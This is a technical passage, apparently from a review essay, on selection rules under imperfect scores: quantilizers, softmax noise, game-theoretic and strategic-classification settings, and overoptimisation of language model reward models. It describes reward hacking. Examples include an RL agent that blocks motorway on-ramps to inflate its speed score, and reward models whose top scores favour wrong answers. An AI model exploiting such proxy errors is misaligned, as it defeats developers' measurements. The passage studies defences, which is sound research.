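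The score can mislead whoever chooses q. In the example with 1,000 actions, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the expected score from 950.5 to 995.5, while expected true utility falls from 940.5 to 895.5. *Embedded Agency* describes q as a knob that seems to improve performance while it increases risk, until the system fails, possibly suddenly. A company under pressure to improve its product would be tempted to keep lowering q.

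*Soft Optimization Makes the Value Target Bigger* proposes to derive q from the measured quality of the score instead. The developer tests the score on ordinary outputs that were not part of its training data and calculates an upper bound on its average error. If this is a bound k on the average distance between score and true utility, the best rule is always a quantilizer, and the developer should pick the q with the highest guarantee. For scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with no limit on how bad a single answer could be, the guarantee is

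1 − q/2 − k/q,

which is highest at q = √(2k). An average error of 0.005 gives q = 0.1 and a guaranteed expected true utility of 0.90. If k is 0.5 or more, the developer should ignore the score and draw from the base distribution.

The formula sets q according to the quality of the score rather than how cautious the developer feels, so a better score allows stronger selection. But upper bounds on error can be loose. The post cites a theoretical bound of about 16% for an image classifier whose actual error was about 1.8%. A bound nine times too high would triple q from 0.1 to 0.3 and reduce the benefit.

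The post also considers a developer who has a probability distribution over each option's true utility and a bound on how well those distributions fit. In that case, the best rule sometimes excludes the highest-scoring options because their estimates are too uncertain. This brings the method closer to the Bayesian policy of correcting the estimates and makes it similarly sensitive to a wrong prior.

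Testing also can't establish k if a rare answer could do unlimited harm. An answer that the model gives once in 100,000 draws has a 90% chance of not appearing in a review of 10,000 outputs. If its hidden harm were 1,000, it would add 0.01 to k, tripling the average error of 0.005 assumed above. A developer therefore also needs a limit on the harm one answer could do in order to trust the derived q.

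## Selection when other people respond to the rule

Job applicants, websites and companies that enter models on a public leaderboard can learn how the selector works and change what they submit, so noise in the rule can affect the options as well as the choice. Sixteen answers from a language model, by contrast, stay the same whatever rule the developer uses to choose among them.

### Quantal response equilibrium

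*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) models people who respond noisily to one another. Each player is more likely to choose options with higher expected payoffs, given the other players' actual noisy play. A quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning that when every player responds to the equilibrium probabilities, their responses reproduce them. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is instead a best response to the others'. If the noisy responses follow the softmax formula, the result is a logit equilibrium, which approaches a Nash equilibrium as λ goes to infinity.

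A version of the game matching pennies shows the difference. Row chooses Up or Down while Column chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

Let p be Row's chance of playing Up and r Column's chance of playing Right. Row expects X(1 − r) from Up and r from Down, while Column expects p from Right and 1 − p from Left. The logit equilibrium therefore solves

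p = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[X(1 − r) − r])),

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ[2p − 1])).

When X = 1, p = r = ½ solves both equations for every λ and is also the Nash equilibrium. When X = 4 and λ = 1, Up would be worth 1.5 more than Down if Column tossed a coin, so Row would play Up 82% of the time. Column would respond by playing Right 65% of the time, which would reduce Row's chance of playing Up to 68%. Repeating these steps leads to the figures in the last row below.

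| | Up | Right |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1, Nash and logit | 50% | 50% |
| X = 4, Nash | 50% | 80% |
| X = 4, logit with λ = 1 | 72% | 61% |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row still plays Up half the time even though Up now pays four times as much, because any other probability would give Column a reason to always play the same side. Column's behaviour changes instead. Column plays Right 80% of the time, the only probability that makes Up and Down equally good for Row.

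People do respond to their own payoffs. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) discuss experiments by Jack Ochs in which row players chose Up more often when X was higher. The logit equilibrium predicts this effect but exaggerates it. *Quantal response equilibria*, a guide to the game theory software Gambit, includes one block of Ochs's data for X = 4, in which players chose Up 53% of the time and Right 63%. With λ fitted to these data, the logit equilibrium predicts 62% for both. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) dispute whether such data could ever refute the general theory.

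A little noise can also change behaviour a lot, because each player responds to the noise of the others. *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2018) describes an experiment in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. The lower-priced seller sells one unit, and the higher-priced seller sells a smaller quantity at the same low price. Each seller gains by undercutting the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60. The average price was 68 when the higher-priced seller sold 0.2 units and 121 when that seller sold 0.8 units. Undercutting gains little in the second case, so sellers often charge more than 60, which makes higher prices more profitable for their rivals.

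### Being unpredictable

A Nash mixture protects a player because the opponent can't gain by predicting it. Softmax noise depends on the player's own payoffs, so it can leave a pattern for the opponent to exploit. In the logit equilibrium above, a Column player who switched to always playing Right would win 72% of the time, compared with 50% against Row's Nash mixture. Reducing the noise doesn't necessarily remove the pattern. In Gambit's calculations for a rescaled version of the game, Row plays Up 59% of the time at λ = 1 and 62% at λ = 2 and λ = 3, and returns to 50% only as λ goes to infinity.

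Suppose a security team can check one of two servers each night. The team loses 4 if an attack on the first server succeeds and 1 if an attack on the second succeeds. The attacker gains what the team loses, and a check stops any attack on that server. The team minimizes its worst-case expected loss by checking the first server with 80% probability and the second with 20%, which makes the expected loss 0.8 whichever server the attacker chooses. The table compares this strategy with softmax selection that uses the possible losses as scores, assuming that the attacker knows the probabilities but not which server will be checked that night.

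| Rule | Checks on first server | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss (λ = 0) | 50% | 2.00 |
| Softmax, λ = 0.46 | 80% | 0.80 |
| Softmax, λ = 1 | 95% | 0.95 |
| Top-score selection | 100% | 1.00 |

Softmax matches the best mixture at one value of λ, but the team has to solve the game to find that value. With more options, there may be no such value. If the team adds a third server worth 2, the best mixture never checks the server worth 1 and limits the loss to 1.33. Softmax always checks that server some of the time, and its loss is at least 1.53.

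*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) defines a strategy's exploitability in a zero-sum game as the amount a fully rational opponent can win beyond the value of the game. The softmax team's exploitability at λ = 1 is 0.15. The paper also considers players who commit to a strategy against an opponent who responds noisily. If the attacker in the two-server example follows softmax with λ = 1, the team does best to check the first server about 93% of the time, which reduces its expected loss from 0.80 to 0.71. But if the attacker is fully rational, the same strategy has an expected loss of 0.93.

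The opponent's noise is therefore a reason to change the mixture rather than copy the noise. *Beyond Best Response* (2026) treats such commitment as insurance against a wrong model of the attacker. It also shows that, for typical payoffs, the approach converges to the standard solution for a fully rational attacker as the attacker's λ grows.

A language model's ordinary sampling noise is not a reliable source of strategic mixing either. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) describes this noise as uncontrollable and biased, so its experiments supply a random move each round, which the model can use or ignore. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) compares ways of choosing which model should play a game, including adversarial bandit algorithms, which randomise in case an opponent controls the payoffs. But the opponent is a fixed language model, so the comparison provides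 little evidence about opponents that adapt to the selection rule.

### Candidates who game a known score

Noise can help a selector even when candidates only want to be selected and aren't trying to harm it. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) studies an institution that sees one feature of each candidate, such as a test score, and publishes the probability of acceptance for each value of that feature. Candidates can then pay to change their feature, and they do so if the gain in their chance of acceptance exceeds the cost. Changing the feature doesn't change how qualified they are.

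In one of their examples, half the candidates are unqualified and have feature 1, and the other half are qualified and have feature 2. Acceptance is worth 1 to a candidate, and changing from feature 1 to feature 2 costs 0.5. If the institution accepts only feature 2, every unqualified candidate changes and the institution accepts everyone. Accepting everyone or no one regardless of feature is no better, so without randomness the institution judges at most half the candidates correctly. If it instead always accepts feature 2 and accepts feature 1 half the time, changing gains a candidate only 0.5, which doesn't exceed the cost, so nobody changes. The institution then judges all the qualified candidates and half the unqualified ones correctly, for an accuracy of 75%.

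More generally, if it costs k to change features, with k below 1, the institution can accept people with feature 1 with probability 1 − k and reach an accuracy of (1 + k)/2. The advantage disappears when k is 0. It also disappears when k is 1 or more, because a strict rule then deters gaming by itself.

A higher bar can often replace randomness. In another example from the paper, features run from 1 to 100, candidates with at least 50 are qualified, and a candidate gives up a third of the value of being selected for each point of increase. A bar of 52 gives perfect accuracy, because candidates at 50 and 51 will raise their features to reach it but those at 49 won't. Randomness improves accuracy only when no such bar exists, for example because the features have a maximum or candidates can make some changes without giving anything up.

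With the bar at 52, some qualified candidates still have to game the rule even though their qualification was already visible. Braverman and Garg therefore define efficiency as accuracy minus the qualified candidates' gaming costs. They prove that, under mild assumptions about costs, at least one of the most efficient rules gives nobody a reason to game. The theorem does not hold if the institution gives the qualified candidates' costs less weight than accuracy.

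Softmax selection can also remove the incentive to seek undeserved points. A candidate's chance p of selection rises with its score at a rate of λp(1 − p) per point, which is at most λ/4. Suppose the candidate gains 1 from being selected and loses k for each undeserved point it adds. If λ is at most 4k, adding such points never benefits the candidate, whatever the other candidates do. However, keeping λ this low makes selection less accurate. With k = 0.5, λ can be at most 2, and the better of two honest candidates whose scores differ by 0.2 is selected only 60% of the time.

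The institution must also keep its promise to randomise. In the example with two features, once all candidates have kept their true features, it could reach 100% accuracy by rejecting everyone with feature 1. Candidates who expect this will game the rule again, and accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that this temptation exists whenever a randomised rule is more accurate than every fixed one. They suggest making the information noisy instead. This may be easier than making an institution ignore what it knows. If unqualified candidates who don't game appear to have feature 2 half the time, accepting only candidates who appear to have feature 2 again gives 75% accuracy, and the institution has no clearer information that would tempt it to change the rule.

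### Mixing between rules

An institution can also pick one of several scoring rules at random for each decision. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) analyses an even mixture of two classifiers, where candidates know both but not which one will judge them. Some candidates could game either classifier but not both, so they succeed only half the time. Others decide that a 50% chance of passing isn't worth the effort. A third group already passes one classifier and doesn't try to satisfy the other. Mixing helps if the candidates it deters are mostly unqualified, which is more likely when both classifiers are accurate but candidates must game them in different ways.

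Geary and Gouk tested pairs of decision trees on data about credit card fraud, loans and houses, with simulated candidates. The mixture raised accuracy over the best single tree by up to 13, 8 and 15 percentage points, respectively. These are the largest gaps across the costs of gaming they tested, so they probably overstate the usual benefit. The advantage appeared only at intermediate costs, and using more than two trees added little.

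At first, a single secret tree did at least as well as the mixture. On the fraud data, though, simulated candidates who shared their results identified the tree within 100 observations, and its accuracy then fell below the mixture's. Candidates who learn more about the mixture still don't know what the next draw will be.

For a selector of AI outputs, the closest equivalent would be to choose at random between two good reward models for each decision. Applying softmax to a single score doesn't have the same effect, because it is still predictable which features raise a candidate's chances.

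### Submitting more entries

Noise may lead candidates to submit more entries instead of better ones. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta had 27 private versions on the leaderboard.

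Because votes are a noisy measure of quality, even identical entries can receive different scores. Singh and colleagues submitted two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap is well within the margin of error, so a company that published only the higher score would gain places by luck. In their simulations, the best score also rises with the number of versions, but the paper reports inconsistent effect sizes (about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another).

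Softmax selection also rewards extra copies, as with the red and blue buses, if the selector starts by treating all entries as equally likely. In that case, m copies of an entry have the same total weight as a single entry that scores log(m)/λ higher. Ten copies are equivalent to an extra 0.46 points at λ = 5 and 1.15 points at λ = 2. Lowering λ to deter candidates from inflating their scores increases the advantage of extra copies, so the designer can't solve both problems by adjusting λ alone.

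Limits on entries address the second problem directly. Singh and colleagues recommend a public cap, for example three versions per company at a time, and a ban on withdrawing scores. Choosing a company first and then one of its versions, as in the nested logit remedy, would also work as long as companies can't register under several names.

### Changing the score instead

A designer who can commit to a rule may not need noise. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies a designer who gives each person a graded outcome, such as a search ranking or an interest rate, that should match a hidden quality. The designer sees a number that people can inflate, some better than others. The outcome is a constant plus β times this number. A higher β uses more of the information but encourages more gaming.

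In their numerical example, a designer who ignores gaming sets β = 1. One who keeps re-estimating β from the latest data settles at 0.68. One who commits to a value does best with 0.59, which deliberately gives the number less weight than the data would justify. Their formula gives average squared errors of 1.00, 0.32 and 0.29 respectively. Most of the improvement in this example comes from recognising that people game the number, and commitment adds a little more.

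Random noise would only do harm in this model. Noise that averages zero leaves people's incentives unchanged, because they care about the expected outcome, and its variance adds to the error. Braverman and Garg's institution benefits from noise because it can only accept or reject, so a lottery is its only way to respond gradually to a feature. A system that must return a single answer has the same limit, but one that divides traffic or funding among several candidates can vary their shares without a lottery.

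Flattening the score also requires commitment, because once people respond to β = 0.59, the data support a weight of 0.74 and the designer is tempted to raise it. Frankel and Kartik add that competition makes this commitment harder to keep, since a bank that underuses credit data is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. When several measures are available, their results suggest reducing the weight most on those that are easiest to manipulate. A lender could rely less on a borrower's current credit use and more on the length of the credit history, if the history is harder to fake.

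## Whether errors grow among the top-scored options

When nobody changes their behavior in response to the selection rule, the case for noise depends mainly on whether the highest scores are less trustworthy than middling ones. If they aren't, noise only makes the AI more likely to choose worse options. Whether they are depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger, and on whether the scores of bad options contain larger errors than those of good ones.

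### Light and heavy tails

Errors have a heavy tail if large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, so that exp(ax) × P(error > x) tends to infinity as x grows, for every positive a. Otherwise the tail is light. Normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 have a light tail, and an error above 8 is about 50 billion times rarer than one above 4. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, the tail is heavy, and an error above 8 is only eight times rarer than one above 4.

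Suppose that half of a model's answers are good (true utility 1), half are bad (true utility 0), and each answer's score is its true utility plus an independent error. An answer with score s then has an error of s − 1 if it is good and s if it is bad, so its chance of being good depends on how likely an error of s − 1 is compared with an error of s. The table gives the expected true utility at each score.

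| Errors | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 | s = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Laplace (exponential tails), scale 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that these limits follow the same pattern for any bounded true utility. With Student's t errors, whose tail falls like 1/x³, an error of 100 is nearly as common as one of 99, so a score of 100 gives almost no information about the answer.

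Top-score selection is therefore the best rule for normal errors, and it loses nothing with Laplace errors. With Student's t errors, moderate selection does better. A quantilizer that keeps the top 13% of answers has an expected true utility of 0.74, compared with 0.58 for one that keeps the top 0.13%. Even the sharpest selection does no worse here than a random draw. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish this weak form of Goodhart's law, in which overoptimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful.

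### How heavy tails defeat a KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a KL penalty protects a language model trained on a faulty score. They prove that weakening the penalty raises expected true utility without limit if true utility has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it.

The best distribution under a KL penalty is softmax, whose weight exp(λ(u + error)) splits into exp(λu) × exp(λ × error), where u is true utility. If the error is independent of u, its factor cancels from the distribution of u, so softmax selection does exactly as well as it would with a perfect score. If u is also normal with a variance of 1, selection raises its expected value by λ, so a developer who sets λ = 1 instead of 5 gives up 4 standard deviations of true utility.

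The cancellation requires the average of exp(λ × error) to be finite. Laplace errors with scale 1 count as light-tailed, but they meet this condition only for λ below 1, so the theorem needs a somewhat stricter definition of a light tail. Heavy-tailed errors fail the condition at every positive λ.

When scores have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues prove that a distribution can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence from the original distribution is arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that ordinary outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1, so that the average score is 1.5. For a high threshold t, we can shift probability to the outputs above it until they make up a share c/t of the total, keeping the relative probabilities on each side unchanged. Outputs above t have an average score of 1.5t, so they contribute 1.5c to the expected score whatever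 t is. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log(ct²), which shrinks to zero as t grows because the logarithm grows more slowly than t. For c = 10, the figures are as follows.

| Threshold t | Share above t | Expected score | KL divergence | Largest ratio to base probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 | 100 thousand |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.02 | 1 billion |

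With c = 100 and a threshold t of one million, the expected score is 151.5 and the divergence is 0.003. If the high scores come from independent heavy-tailed errors, the outputs above t are no better than average, so true utility does not rise. A light tail prevents such a small divergence from raising the score this much. If the chance of a score above t were exp(−t), placing a share 10/t of outputs above t would require a divergence that approaches 10 as t rises.

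The theorem proves that such a distribution exists, but Kwa and colleagues note that training may not find it. However, softmax selection from a very large pool would tend towards it. If one candidate's error adds 50 to its score, even λ = 0.1 gives it 148 times the weight of an equally good candidate with no error. The softmax hedge against the worst error has the same weakness, because its limit on errors also requires an average of exp(λ × error) to be finite. KL-based noise therefore gives up gains when errors are independent and light-tailed, and may not protect against errors when they are heavy-tailed.

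### Bounded scores and capped ratios

One reply is to bound the scores, since a bounded score cannot have a heavy tail. If a developer caps every score at a ceiling and breaks ties at random, top-score selection draws from all the outputs that reach the ceiling, just as a quantilizer would. Compressing scores into a fixed range without creating ties doesn't help best-of-N, which uses only their order. Kwa and colleagues warn that some true utilities do take extreme values. With clipped rewards, a stock-trading system would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

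Another reply is to cap how much selection can multiply any output's probability, as quantilizers and best-of-N do. In the table, the probability of an output scoring above 1,000 rises ten-million-fold even though the KL divergence is only 0.15. Best-of-100 would return such an output at most once in ten million selections.

The chi-squared penalty discourages large ratios without setting a fixed cap. The chi-squared divergence, χ², is the sum over options of p(x)²/p₀(x), minus 1. Across the three rows of the table, χ² rises from about 10,000 to 100,000 to 1 million while the KL divergence falls.

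Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a guarantee based on this divergence. Rescale the score and true utility so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the base distribution, and let r > 0 be their correlation there. The score then equals ru + e, where the remainder e is uncorrelated with u and has variance 1 − r². Under a new distribution p, the expected score is r times the expected true utility plus the expected value of e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last term is at most √((1 − r²)χ²), so

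expected true utility ≥ (1/r) × [expected score − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

This holds no matter how the errors depend on true utility, provided both variances are finite. In the medicine example, r is 0.82. For softmax selection at λ = 1, the inequality, converted back to the original units, gives a lower bound of 0.34 on expected true utility. The actual value is 0.38, and the KL-based formula gave 0.43. Always returning answer A, which gets the dose wrong, has an expected true utility of 0.2, and the bound is 0.199.

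A developer can estimate r from ordinary outputs, although the sample may miss rare errors, as with quantilizers. The guarantee can also be very cautious. If r is 0.9 and scores are normal, a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% is guaranteed to gain at least 0.50 standard deviations of true utility, but one that keeps the top 1% is not guaranteed any gain. If true utility and score were jointly normal, the top-1% quantilizer would gain 2.4 standard deviations.

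Laidlaw and colleagues tested penalties in five reinforcement learning tasks. In the traffic task, the score was average speed, and a system trained without a penalty blocked motorway on-ramps so that cars already on the road could go faster. The researchers applied each penalty either to the system's actions or to the combinations of situations and actions it reached. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

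| Task | Base behaviour | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, situations and actions | χ², situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

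Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In insulin dosing, nearly all of the further improvement came from penalising the situations reached, and switching from KL to chi-squared added little. The two penalty targets are equivalent for a language model that gives a single answer, and there the chi-squared advantage of 0.13 is smaller than the standard deviation between KL runs (0.27). These figures use the best strength for each penalty, which a developer could not identify without access to the true reward.

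Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared KL with a family of stricter penalties, including a version of chi-squared, in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They made a reward model's scores heavy-tailed by raising them to powers of up to 10, then trained a small language model on them. Under the KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under the stricter penalties, they generally rose and levelled off. But the researchers gave every penalty the same weight, and the stricter penalties are larger for the same change in behaviour. Weaker selection may therefore explain part of the benefit.

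### Early measurements and a puzzle

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the best-known evidence of overoptimisation in 2022. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for true utility and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As selection by a small model became stronger, the small model's scores kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell. For best-of-N, the large model's score gain followed the curve d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero when the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a general pattern in which the gap between score and true reward grows predictably with optimisation.

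Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails directly in 2024. They had the reward model Starling 7B score 16,000 short texts written by a Llama 7B chat model, and the scores looked roughly normal. So did the scores that a smaller reward model, based on Pythia 1.4B, gave to 30,000 random sequences of tokens. Starling's scores for random sequences were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for sequences that would get undeservedly high scores from Starling. Using the highest-scoring one for 1% of answers would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the expected score by only about 0.02.

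Samples of this size cannot rule out a mildly heavy tail. Statisticians often describe a tail by a shape parameter that is zero for exponential tails and positive for heavy ones. According to a formula in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), an estimate from the top 1% of 16,000 scores has a standard error of about 0.08 when the true shape is zero. A tail that falls like 1/x¹⁰ has a shape of 0.1, so it would be hard to distinguish from an exponential tail with this much data.

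The two sets of findings are hard to reconcile if errors are independent of true utility, because light-tailed errors should not then cause the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues mention that the reward models in the earlier experiments may have had heavier tails, but think it more likely that errors and true utility are related.

### When errors depend on true utility

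Scoring errors are probably not independent of answer quality, because the features that inflate a score can also make an answer worse. For example, a confident tone may raise a reward model's score for an answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug, and also lead a reader to trust that dose. The size of the errors may also vary with quality, for instance if a reward model scores good answers consistently but overrates some bad ones and underrates others.

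The result for normal errors can reverse just because errors vary more for some answers than for others. In the earlier example, answers are equally likely to be good or bad. If the errors have a standard deviation of 1 for good answers and 1.5 for bad ones, expected true utility is 0.65 at a score of 1 and 0.69 at 2, but 0.12 at 5 and almost zero at 10. Very high scores come almost entirely from bad answers, so choosing the top-scored answer from a large enough pool does worse than choosing at random. Gui and colleagues prove that, with normal errors, extreme scores indicate the level of true utility whose errors vary most.

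Kwa and colleagues give a similar example. True utility is standard normal, and the score is exact except when true utility lies between −1 and 1, where it has a normal error with variance 4. The error averages zero at every level of true utility. Yet an option that scores 10 almost certainly comes from this middle range and has a large error, and its expected true utility is only about 0.56. As the score rises, this figure tends to 1, not to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better options in the middle range need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score. Their main point still holds, since expected true utility stays bounded even though the errors are light-tailed.

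A correlation between error and utility can do even more damage. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, find that true utility still rises with the score when normal errors are correlated with utility, but they assume that utility varies more than the error. Without that assumption, the relationship can reverse. For example, if utility has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true utility by 0.25.

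Majka and El-Mhamdi also study a case with heavy-tailed errors that tend to be larger for worse options. True utility has a minimum of 0 and an average of 1. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x, options that score above 100 have an expected true utility of about 0.01. If the chance is 1/x², a lighter tail, their expected true utility falls to about 0.0001. A developer therefore can't reliably judge the harm from the weight of the tail without also knowing which options have the large errors.

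### Recent reward models

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, measured the spread of scores among right and wrong answers. Best-of-N succeeds when the best-scored right answer beats the best-scored wrong one. For normal scores, the highest of n draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. If right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, wrong answers catch up at about

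n = exp(D² / (2S²)),

where D is the difference between the means and S is the difference between the standard deviations. If D is 2 and S is 0.5, this happens at about 3,000 candidates. If D is 1, it happens at about 7, although the approximation is poor for so few.

Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. In 71% of cases, right answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of wrong answers were more spread out. Average accuracy still improved as the pool of candidates grew. With one 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose from 33% at 32 candidates to 39% at 8,192. Accuracy fell from 16% to 5% on a subset of problems, but the researchers selected that subset because accuracy fell. Many of the score distributions also had short upper tails, so the formula for normally distributed scores may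 predict a decline in accuracy at too small a pool size.

Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per question. In 59 of the 65 combinations, answers in the top eighth by score were at least as accurate as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. With one of those models, accuracy peaked at two candidates and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the second candidate onwards. For one of these three, a Starling 7B model, the drop was 16.5 points, although Starling's scores had looked light-tailed in 2024. Both 2026 studies used tasks with checkable answers, and neither covers language models prompted to act as judges.

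In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) propose setting the amount of caution from the scores alone. Their method estimates the shape of the upper tail for each prompt and selects more cautiously when the tail is heavy. They report better results than fixed rules on mathematics, multiple-choice and preference tests. But in Gui and colleagues' data, a simple measure of the spread of top scores did worse than chance at predicting where a limit on N would help. The accuracy of top-scored answers and the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy both predicted this very well. Gui and colleagues did not test Best-of-Tails, which uses a different measure.

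Checking the accuracy of top-scored answers requires correct labels, and the results apply only to pools of the size tested. If a reward model is wrong only on the top-scored thousandth of answers, the error can change the expected true utility of best-of-16 by at most 1.6% of the range of true utility, and that of best-of-1,000 by at most 63%.

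## Tests of softmax selection and of corrected scores

When a reward model's highest scores are the least reliable, a developer can make selection less sharp or correct the scores. Researchers have tested both remedies on language models and, in November 2026, on simulated robots. Most tests of softmax selection compare it with best-of-N at the same N. That comparison favours softmax whenever N is too large, because drawing fewer candidates would also help. A fairer test would compare softmax at its best λ with best-of-N at its best N.

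### Tuning the noise with true utilities

HedgeTune, the tuning algorithm of Khalaf and colleagues, needs a sample of answers for which the developer has both the score and the true utility. The true utilities can come from a language model acting as a judge, or from a reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The algorithm then takes these steps:

1. It replaces each score with its percentile u among the sampled answers.
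2. For a trial setting, it calculates how likely the selection rule is to return an answer at each percentile. For best-of-N, this density is N·uᴺ⁻¹.
3. It multiplies the density by the rate at which its logarithm changes with the setting. For best-of-N the rate is 1/N + log u. For soft best-of-N it is u minus the average percentile that the lottery would return from the same pool.
4. It multiplies the result by true utility and adds up over the percentiles, which gives the slope of expected true utility.
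5. It searches for the setting at which the slope is zero, and rounds N to a whole number.

For softmax, this is the point of zero covariance. For best-of-N on the toy curve proportional to u¹²(1 − u), the slope is zero at N = √156, or about 12.5. On the same curve, softmax selection from a very large pool has an expected true utility of 0.67 at its best λ of about 13.5, compared with 0.68 for best-of-12 and 0.32 for best-of-80. The tuned softmax is therefore much better than best-of-80, but a developer could do as well by drawing 12 candidates and taking the top-scoring one.

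Khalaf and colleagues first tested tuned softmax on scores with a deliberate error. A small language model, Pythia-1.4B, wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt, and a second Pythia model scored them. The researchers set true utility equal to the score for most responses, but made it fall as the score rose among the top-scored 5%. With about 50 or more candidates, softmax with the best λ had about 10% higher expected true utility than best-of-N.

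With 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one falls in the faulty 5%, and best-of-N then returns such a response. With 14 candidates, the chance is 51%. The 10% gain is therefore over a version of best-of-N that draws too many candidates for this error. The gain also depends on knowing the best λ, which the researchers could find because they had defined the true utilities.

A second set of tests used errors that arose in training. The true utilities came from AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers used its judgements to train much smaller reward models, with 44 million parameters each, on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. Half of the small models were trained on labels with 25% noise, to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each small model scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts.

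When true utility rose and then fell with N, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ and best-of-N with a well-chosen N both reached the peak and stayed there. When selecting by a small model's scores always lowered true utility, the best λ was zero. The tests confirm that tuning prevents the decline but give little reason to tune λ instead of N.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of candidates and always picks the one with the highest score. The number is 1 plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. With μ = 9, the rule draws ten candidates on average and returns an answer at the 90th percentile on average. Softmax selection reaches the same average percentile at λ = 10.1. When the two rules have equal expected percentiles, their KL divergences from the base distribution differ by at most 0.007. A developer can therefore closely approximate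 softmax selection by randomizing the number of candidates instead of the choice among them.

### Why an intermediate temperature can be best

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) studies a regression model simple enough to solve. A trained model makes N normally distributed guesses at a number. A judge scores each guess by the negative of its squared distance from the judge's own estimate, and softmax selection uses these scores to pick one guess. The score is misspecified if the judge's estimate is wrong.

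In the simplest case, the right answer is 0, and the guesses have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let the judge's estimate be e. For a very large pool, the selected guess then has mean we and variance 1 − w, where w = 2λ/(1 + 2λ) rises from 0 to 1 as selection becomes sharper. The expected squared error is

w²e² + 1 − w.

As w rises from zero, the spread of the guesses starts to shrink immediately, while the error from the judge's bias grows only with the square of w, so a little selection always helps here. If e is above 0.71, the error is smallest at w = 1/(2e²). If the judge is closer to the truth than that, top-score selection from a large pool is best. The table gives the expected squared error.

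| Judge's estimate e | Random draw | Best-of-N, very large N | Best-of-N, best N | Softmax, best λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 (very large N) | 0.25 (λ → ∞) |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.77 (N = 2) | 0.75 (λ = 0.5) |
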